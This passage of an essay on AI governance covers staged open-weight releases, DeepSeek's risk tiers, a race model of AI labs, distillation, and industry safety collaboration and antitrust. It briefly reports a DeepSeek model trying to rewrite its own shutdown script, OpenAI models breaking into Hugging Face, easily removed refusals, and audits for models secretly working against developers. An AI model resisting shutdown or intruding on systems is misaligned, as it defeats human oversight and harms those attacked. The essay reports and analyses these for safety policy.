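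This account comes partly from Z.AI and omits how long the partners had, what they found, and what finding would have stopped the release. Under the framework, the remaining risk of an open model depends largely on whether its safety training survives further training. Anthropic's researchers later found that GLM-5.3's refusals were easy to remove. By the framework's reasoning, Z.AI should have given those refusals very little weight when it decided to publish. The stages may still have helped defenders prepare, but no published evidence shows how much.

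DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its rules on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company remains committed to open weights but will approve hosted access and downloads separately. It will rate each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Each rating depends on how the model compares with others at the time.

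| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed ones | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above leading closed models | Analysis showing a documented margin of safety below the red lines, and committee approval |

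According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release without the filters used in its hosted service. A recent outside assessment by Concordia AI suggests how much those filters can matter. In one test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the filters on and 40% without them. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek commissioned the assessment.

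凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek can pause a release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The company also plans to state in each model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. Such disclosure would be unusual. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

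DeepSeek's policy has two main weaknesses: it relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits, and it doesn't promise that DeepSeek will publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. DeepSeek's own staff make up the ethics committee, though the committee may invite outside experts. So outsiders may learn that DeepSeek found the margin sufficient without being able to check that finding.

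The other weakness is that the ceiling of the lowest tier, L1, rises as companies publish more capable models. Once any company publishes a model with a dangerous ability, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model falls into L1 and avoids the red-line analysis. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, so it would probably have been L1 in that area. A fixed limit that applied to every tier would close this gap.

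It is also unclear whether the policy still stands. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, a day after it went up.

### One model in two fields

Take an invented model called Heron. Its developer has tested it with and without safeguards, and has the following results.

| Test | Heron with safeguards | Heron without safeguards | Best open rival | Best closed model |
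|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on biology laboratory problems | 4% | 42% | 42% | 60% |
| Steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 6 | 22 | 17 | 28 |

The column with safeguards shows how Heron would behave if hosted. A decision about the weights should be based on the next column.

In biology, Heron is level with a model that anyone can already download, so publishing it would add no material risk by the standard that Thinking Machines applied to Inkling. DeepSeek's stricter rules classify a model that only equals the strongest open one as L2 and require a red-line analysis. DeepSeek's approach seems better, because if a model scoring 42% could give an untrained person serious help with a weapon, the existing open model would be a serious danger, and releasing a second one would make that danger harder to contain.

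Suppose the analysis finds that Heron is well short of the biological red line. The developer still can't publish the weights, because in cyber offence Heron completes five more steps than any open rival. The developer can't release the weights for biology alone, so the stricter result applies to the whole model.

It could try to weaken Heron's hacking ability and then test the model again. Alibaba and Tencent have recently released models with reduced ability to attack, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. But weakening a model's abilities is harder for hacking than for biology, and Heron might become less useful to honest users.

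Otherwise the developer can keep Heron on its own servers for a while. It might give software makers and security teams two months of early access, then open a monitored service to everyone. Biologists could use the model from that point, and the developer could offer fine-tuning to laboratories it had vetted. It should also announce what it will review after six months, such as whether makers of widely used software have repaired the flaws that Heron finds.

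If the developer saw little misuse on its monitored service during these six months, it couldn't conclude that the weights would rarely be misused, because people planning a crime have good reason to avoid a company that is watching them. Evidence about repairs is more useful because it applies to attacks from any source.

If a rival published an equally capable model in the meantime, Heron's marginal risk in cyber offence would fall almost to zero. The developer could then more easily justify publishing Heron, provided it was also below the cyber red line. If no rival had done so, the developer would have to decide how long to wait for the slowest defenders, such as hospitals with old equipment.

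### Permanent closure and the last step

Supporters of open models worry that a temporary restriction will never end. Thinking Machines says that its stages don't automatically lead to open weights, and it hasn't yet settled what evidence should move a model to the next stage. A company that earns money from a hosted model always has a commercial reason to ask for more evidence before releasing the weights. Vetting also favours organisations the company already knows. A small defender without the right contacts could go for years without the kind of help that hosted models refused to give Hugging Face after its break-in.

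The developer could reduce this worry by committing in advance to a decision date and to the conditions under which it would publish. An outside body could judge whether the model met those conditions. These steps would not force a company to publish, but they would at least let others see if it broke its promise.

Critics of open release have the opposite complaint, that the last stage is irreversible no matter how many come before it. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that, it turned out after its release, could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but it still circulates widely.

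A worst-case test also can't establish what people will manage to do with the weights later. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI had limited data and fairly simple agent software, and they acknowledge that better tools might have raised their model's scores. Developers test for weeks or months, but people can keep trying to misuse the weights for years, with software that didn't exist at the time of the test. Developers therefore have good reason to leave a wide margin below any red line.

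Whether a stage is worth its delay depends on how much the developer learns from it. Suppose each month of delay costs the public $2 million in lost benefits, and there is a 10% chance that publishing the model would cause a net loss of $100 million. The expected loss from publishing immediately is then $10 million. The developer could instead spend three months on staged access, which would cost the public $6 million, and cancel the release if it discovered the danger.

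| Chance that the stage reveals a real danger | Cost of delay | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $6 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| 40% | $6 million | $6 million | $12 million |
| 10% | $6 million | $9 million | $15 million |

Waiting has a lower expected cost than publishing at once only in the first row. A stage that reveals little costs more than it saves, unless defenders use the time to make repairs. But the result also depends on the size of the possible loss. If the loss were $1 billion, publishing at once would have an expected cost of $100 million, and even the stage with a 10% chance of revealing the danger would reduce that to $96 million. So a developer might reasonably publish an image or coding model after a short trial and hold back a model with advanced knowledge of viruses for much longer.

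## Collaboration and secrecy among AI laboratories

A laboratory that keeps its weights closed can still share its safety tools, test results, accident reports and research on more capable models, either with rivals or with everyone. The case for secrecy is strong for some of these and weak for others.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Profit is the most obvious reason for secrecy. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model wants to earn the money back before rivals copy its methods. If it couldn't, it might spend less on research. But Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that companies also have selfish reasons to publish. Researchers want to build a reputation, so a laboratory that lets them publish can hire better people.

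Laboratories also worry about theft and misuse. Details of how a company stores its weights could help someone steal them, and a full account of how a model helped testers plan an attack could help a real attacker.

Secrecy wastes effort, because laboratories repeat one another's experiments, including the failures, and it leaves outsiders with claims they can't check. When a company announces how often its closed model refuses harmful requests, readers can't tell how hard the testers tried to get past the refusals. Bostrom thinks developers fool themselves more easily about safety than about ability, because they get more objective feedback about ability. They can see at once that a model can't write working code, but an unsafe model may behave well for months. Outside checks are therefore especially valuable for safety.

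| What a laboratory might share | What others gain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tools | Less repeated work, and protection for companies that can't build their own | Attackers study the tools |
| Safety findings | Warnings about similar models, and claims that outsiders can check | Some findings show how to misuse a model |
| Incident reports | A chance to prevent the same accident | Lawsuits, bad publicity and clues for attackers |
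| Capability research | Faster progress and cheaper products | Lost profit and a closer race |
| Weights | Freedom to inspect, adapt and run the model | Permanent loss of control |

### Training on a rival's answers

A rival can copy some of a laboratory's work even if the laboratory publishes nothing. In distillation, the rival sends the laboratory's model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model on them. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that Chinese companies had been doing this on an industrial scale, using deception to get access.

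Distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one because a model's abilities pass to the copy more reliably than its safeguards do. If a rival distills a closed model and publishes the copy's weights, people can download some of the closed model's abilities without its filters and monitoring. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months.

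It is hard to establish how much distillation contributed to any one model. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Techdirt (2026) reported doubts about this, because Fable 5 had been available only briefly. People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, regards Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that the companies behind the July letter supported distillation.

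Laboratories have responded with more secrecy. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly, it said, for competitive advantage. This makes the model harder to copy, but it also denies outside researchers a useful way to look for deception.

Laboratories might counter distillation better by cooperating. Suppose a rival wants three million answers, and each of three laboratories investigates any customer who asks for more than two million. The rival can take a million from each without being investigated. If the laboratories compared account details and network addresses, they could see the total. Meserole said that the Forum's members had talked cautiously about how to identify distillation but hadn't discussed how to counter it, because they feared breaking antitrust law. Regulators have reason to look closely at such cooperation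 because it would also protect the laboratories' profits.

### A model of the race

Collaboration could backfire if it makes laboratories compete harder. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

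score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions do not affect the outcome.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much ability matters compared with haste. When µ is small, the teams are close in ability, and a weaker team can easily overtake a stronger one by cutting precautions.

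Suppose two teams compete, with e = 1 and µ = 1. Team A has a capability of 0.9 and Team B 0.5, and both teams know this. If both choose complete safety, A wins with a score of −0.1 against B's −0.5, and there is no disaster. But B could win by cutting its safety to 0.5, which would raise its score to 0. A would then cut its own safety to retake the lead.

This stops when A's safety reaches 0.4, because A's score is then 0.5 and B can't beat that even with no precautions. A wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If B's capability were 0.85, A's lead would be only 0.05 and the chance of disaster would be 95%.

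With less information, A would be more careful. If each team knew only its own capability, A would choose 0.45. If neither team knew any capability, including its own, both would choose 0.5. A would still win in both cases.

Armstrong and colleagues averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have and derived these formulas:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster | Holds when | Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 |
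|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(en) | µ ≤ en | 50% |
| Only their own | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | µ ≤ en − e + 1 | 67% |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | µ ≤ e | 67% |

Information about where teams stand raises the danger. Teams without it choose a moderate level of safety, but a team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions, and so does a leader who learns that a rival is close behind. A leader with a big advantage can be more cautious, but the average gap between two teams is only a third of µ.

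When µ = 1 and e = 1, having five teams instead of two also raises the three chances of disaster, to 80%, 83% and 83%. Reducing enmity to e = 0.5 in the two-team case lowers them to 0%, 56% and 42%. Teams that don't much mind losing to each other are thus safer knowing everyone's capability (42%) than knowing only their own (56%).

These percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes a single winner and teams that can't make agreements or submit to inspection, and it leaves out harm by people who misuse a finished AI. Real laboratories can already learn a lot about their rivals by testing released models, so they can't return to the ignorance that gives the lowest risk in the model.

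### When caution gets cheaper

The warning about information concerns capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues didn't include shared safety methods, but these fit into the model easily. Let k be the amount by which complete safety slows a team, so that

score = c − ks

In the original model, k is 1. If the teams share a safety method that halves k, each team's score becomes c − s/2. Doubling every score to 2c − s keeps the teams in the same order, so halving the penalty for caution has the same effect as doubling µ.

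Sharing capability research has the opposite effect, because it brings the teams closer together. If it halves the differences between them, it has the effect of halving µ. For two teams with e = 1, the chances of disaster are:

| What the teams share | Equivalent µ | They know nobody's capability | They know only their own | They know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
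| Nothing | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Safety methods | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The 42% comes from the longer formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for everyone's capability when µ is greater than e:

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)<sup>n+1</sup>/(e(n + 1)µ<sup>n</sup>)

Shared safety methods reduce the danger whatever the teams know, even though each team is free to spend some of the saving on speed.

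If exchanging the method also revealed every team's capability, sharing would still lower the risk from 50% to 42% for teams that previously knew nothing about capability. But if the method reduced the burden of caution by only 20%, their risk would rise to 59%. It would take a reduction of about 37% to keep their risk at 50%. Teams that already knew their own capability start at 67%, so even a small reduction would make them safer. Real laboratories know roughly how good their own AI systems are, so these results support sharing safety methods.

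Methods that improve both safety and capability are harder cases. Training a model on answers that people rate highly makes it less likely to give harmful answers, but also makes it a better product. Sharing such a method could both make it easier for laboratories to be cautious and narrow the gap between competitors, and the model of the race can't be used to tell which effect would be larger.

### Bostrom and OpenAI's change of course

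Bostrom's later paper reaches similar conclusions without the mathematics. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so the race is closer. He is most concerned that a leading developer would lose the option of pausing. Suppose a control system takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is ready. A developer with a one-year lead can do the work and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead can't. A developer in a close race also couldn't use a safeguard that made its AI a hundred times slower without falling behind.

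Bostrom judges openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance too, since rivals who expect to share in its success have less reason to rush. He thinks openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race. Openness about science and code worries him most when advanced AI is near. Early on, in his view, it does less harm because the information would have spread anyway by the time it mattered.

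A laboratory could therefore start open and close later. Bostrom objected that if a laboratory can stop being open whenever it likes, its early openness does not guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

When OpenAI began in December 2015, it encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents. Elon Musk, one of its founders, argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that not everyone concerned about AI safety agreed.

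In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, but that sharing safety research would become more important. In 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because of possible misuse. It offered the next version, GPT-3, through an API without releasing the weights. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it also withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

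Either motive could explain the retreat, so the retreat doesn't show which one mattered more. OpenAI's handling of safety findings is better evidence of its motives, because publishing them usually does a company less commercial harm than publishing a training method. Its record on safety findings is mixed but better than its record on capability research. It published the worst-case tests of gpt-oss, the refusal rates for Astra, and some of its safety tools, but kept its most accurate guard model for itself.

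### Letting others test a closed model

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models that the other had already released, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts.

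Neither company had to give away its weights to learn this. Each also had a commercial reason to find faults that the other might have missed or played down. But as Felstead notes, the tests covered only models that were already public, so they came too late to influence the decision to release them.

OpenAI went further in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it agreed to give four outside groups deep access to its internal models and systems, including unfinished models, source code and training data. Apollo Research will look for models that might secretly work against their developers, and will check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will examine models during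 training.

This arrangement lets outsiders check a laboratory's claims without giving its secrets to rivals. It also covers models before release, when the findings can still lead to changes. However, the public has to trust evaluators chosen by OpenAI. Political pressure contributed to the decision, since OpenAI had already agreed to independent assessments in an accord with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX and Anthropic signed the same accord, and the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

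*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes another compromise, in which laboratories would publish small models that resemble their large closed ones and that outside researchers could freely examine and alter. The proposal relies on evidence that safety methods developed on small models also work on large ones. Researchers could use the small models to develop such methods, but not to find a dangerous ability that only the large model has.

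### Open weights without safety findings

Companies that publish their models' weights can be just as secretive about safety as those that don't. SemiAnalysis found that only 3.6% of leading Chinese companies' models had published safety results, but this figure may exaggerate the neglect. If many of those models are minor variants of a few main ones, a company might reasonably test one version and apply the results to the others.

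Outsiders can test an open model, but each group may be repeating work the developer has already done. Testing also doesn't show them what the developer knew before release or which problems it decided to accept. Customers of a closed model with published refusal rates, such as OpenAI's Astra, therefore have some safety information that users of many open models lack.

### Industry alliances

The Frontier Model Forum is the main channel between leading American laboratories. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They have funded outside safety research, and in March 2025 they announced an agreement to share information about risks. Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works. Just Security points out that neither Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member. The Forum may help its members fix weaknesses, but the public can't judge how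 well, and the small companies that most need help don't take part.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies founded the Coalition for Secure AI in July 2024 under the standards organisation OASIS Open. It publishes guidance on protecting AI systems from attack, for example by checking where a model and its parts came from. Its work mostly concerns security practices that any company can adopt without revealing how it trains its models.

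Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, with Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among its first partners. The alliance promotes open tools such as Safetensors and SPIFFE. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic weren't on the early member lists, although all three worked with Nvidia and Microsoft in an older coalition. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* reports that the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in September. Because the foundation is neutral, the move may make it easier for Nvidia's competitors to join.

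Its most original project is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a draft by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members. Companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses to SAFE, which would notify anyone affected, look for recurring failures, and publish advice or tests. It would treat open and closed systems alike.

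After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, such an exchange could have let investigators compare both companies' records in private. One measure the draft suggests for such cases is blocking unapproved outgoing connections from test systems. A laboratory that read this advice could check its own test environments without knowing which company had made the mistake.

SAFE is inspired by NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others. Pilots have a strong reason to use it, because the American aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. SAFE can't make such an offer. California has sued OpenAI over what its attorney general says were 80 incidents showing a loss of control, including the attack on Hugging Face. A laboratory's lawyers may well advise against writing a frank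 report that could end up in court.

In September 2026, SAFE was still a proposal. The alliance had brought together useful tools, but most of the best-known ones predated it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak* adds that it would standardise the reporting of serious incidents and decide what qualifications outside testers need.

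*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies originally wanted federal oversight. Without it, the three biggest closed laboratories would be writing rules for themselves, and perhaps in practice for smaller rivals. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

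If SAFE and the new authority both go ahead, companies could end up reporting incidents to two separate systems. An accident at a closed laboratory might then never reach the developers of open models who could learn from it. The two groups could avoid this by agreeing on one format for reports.

### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts condemn some automatically, such as agreements to fix prices, divide customers or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

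An agreement to share a safety test doesn't limit what anyone sells, but an agreement to delay new models might. Felstead compares four ways in which laboratories could pause development after a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each laboratory decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Laboratories sign a contract to pause together | High, because a court may see a limit on output |
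| Each laboratory promises a common auditor to pause when any member's model fails | Uncertain, though objective tests and an independent auditor would help |
| The law requires a pause | None |

Laboratories may avoid even lawful cooperation because they aren't sure what the law allows. In late 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and getting an opinion from officials can take months. Private companies and state governments can also sue, so approval from federal officials wouldn't remove all the risk.

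Officials doubt that AI companies need an exemption from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow cooperation on safety and offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He thinks the companies want barriers that keep out challengers. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

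The laboratories disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Amodei has asked for a narrow one. OpenAI says the three companies can coordinate on safety without it.

Both positions make sense if they refer to different kinds of cooperation. Without an antitrust exemption, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and the Forum's members agreed to exchange information. Antitrust law is therefore a poor excuse for keeping safety tools and most safety findings secret. Joint delays and joint limits on who can use a new model carry much more legal risk. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, so he has more reason to want legal protection.

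Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, with two members of the House, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would protect information-sharing and coordinated delays. It covers six kinds of risk, including help with weapons, distillation by China and three other countries, and loss of human control. Companies would have to prove they acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay. Just Security's article supports the bill, and its authors' institute advised the sponsors.

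The bill follows a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that Congress had extended that law only until 11 December 2026. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators also tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption for AI into the annual defence bill. By early November the full Senate hadn't begun to debate its version of the defence bill.

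### Legal protection in return for open weights

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting laboratories cooperate on safety and on preventing distillation without fear of antitrust lawsuits. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks.

The proposal addresses Ferguson's worry about barriers. If the leading laboratories cooperate more closely, smaller companies at least get good models to build on. American companies now publish open models irregularly, and a regular schedule would also let smaller companies plan. The think tank's main aim is to compete with Chinese developers, whose models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

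The trade has a safety weakness. The American models would have to be good enough to attract users away from Chinese ones, and a model that beat the best existing open model would let anyone download a more capable system than they can now. The think tank accepts that few models would be both strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish. A promised release schedule would also put pressure on the testers, since a laboratory that missed a release might lose its legal protection.

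The trade also ties sharing safety findings to releasing models, although laboratories can do one without the other. A company that judged its models too dangerous to publish could lose protection when it warns its rivals about the same danger. Congress could instead ask laboratories to publish the safety findings they exchange, after removing details that would help attackers. Smaller developers would then benefit from the cooperation, and no laboratory would have to release a model it couldn't withdraw.
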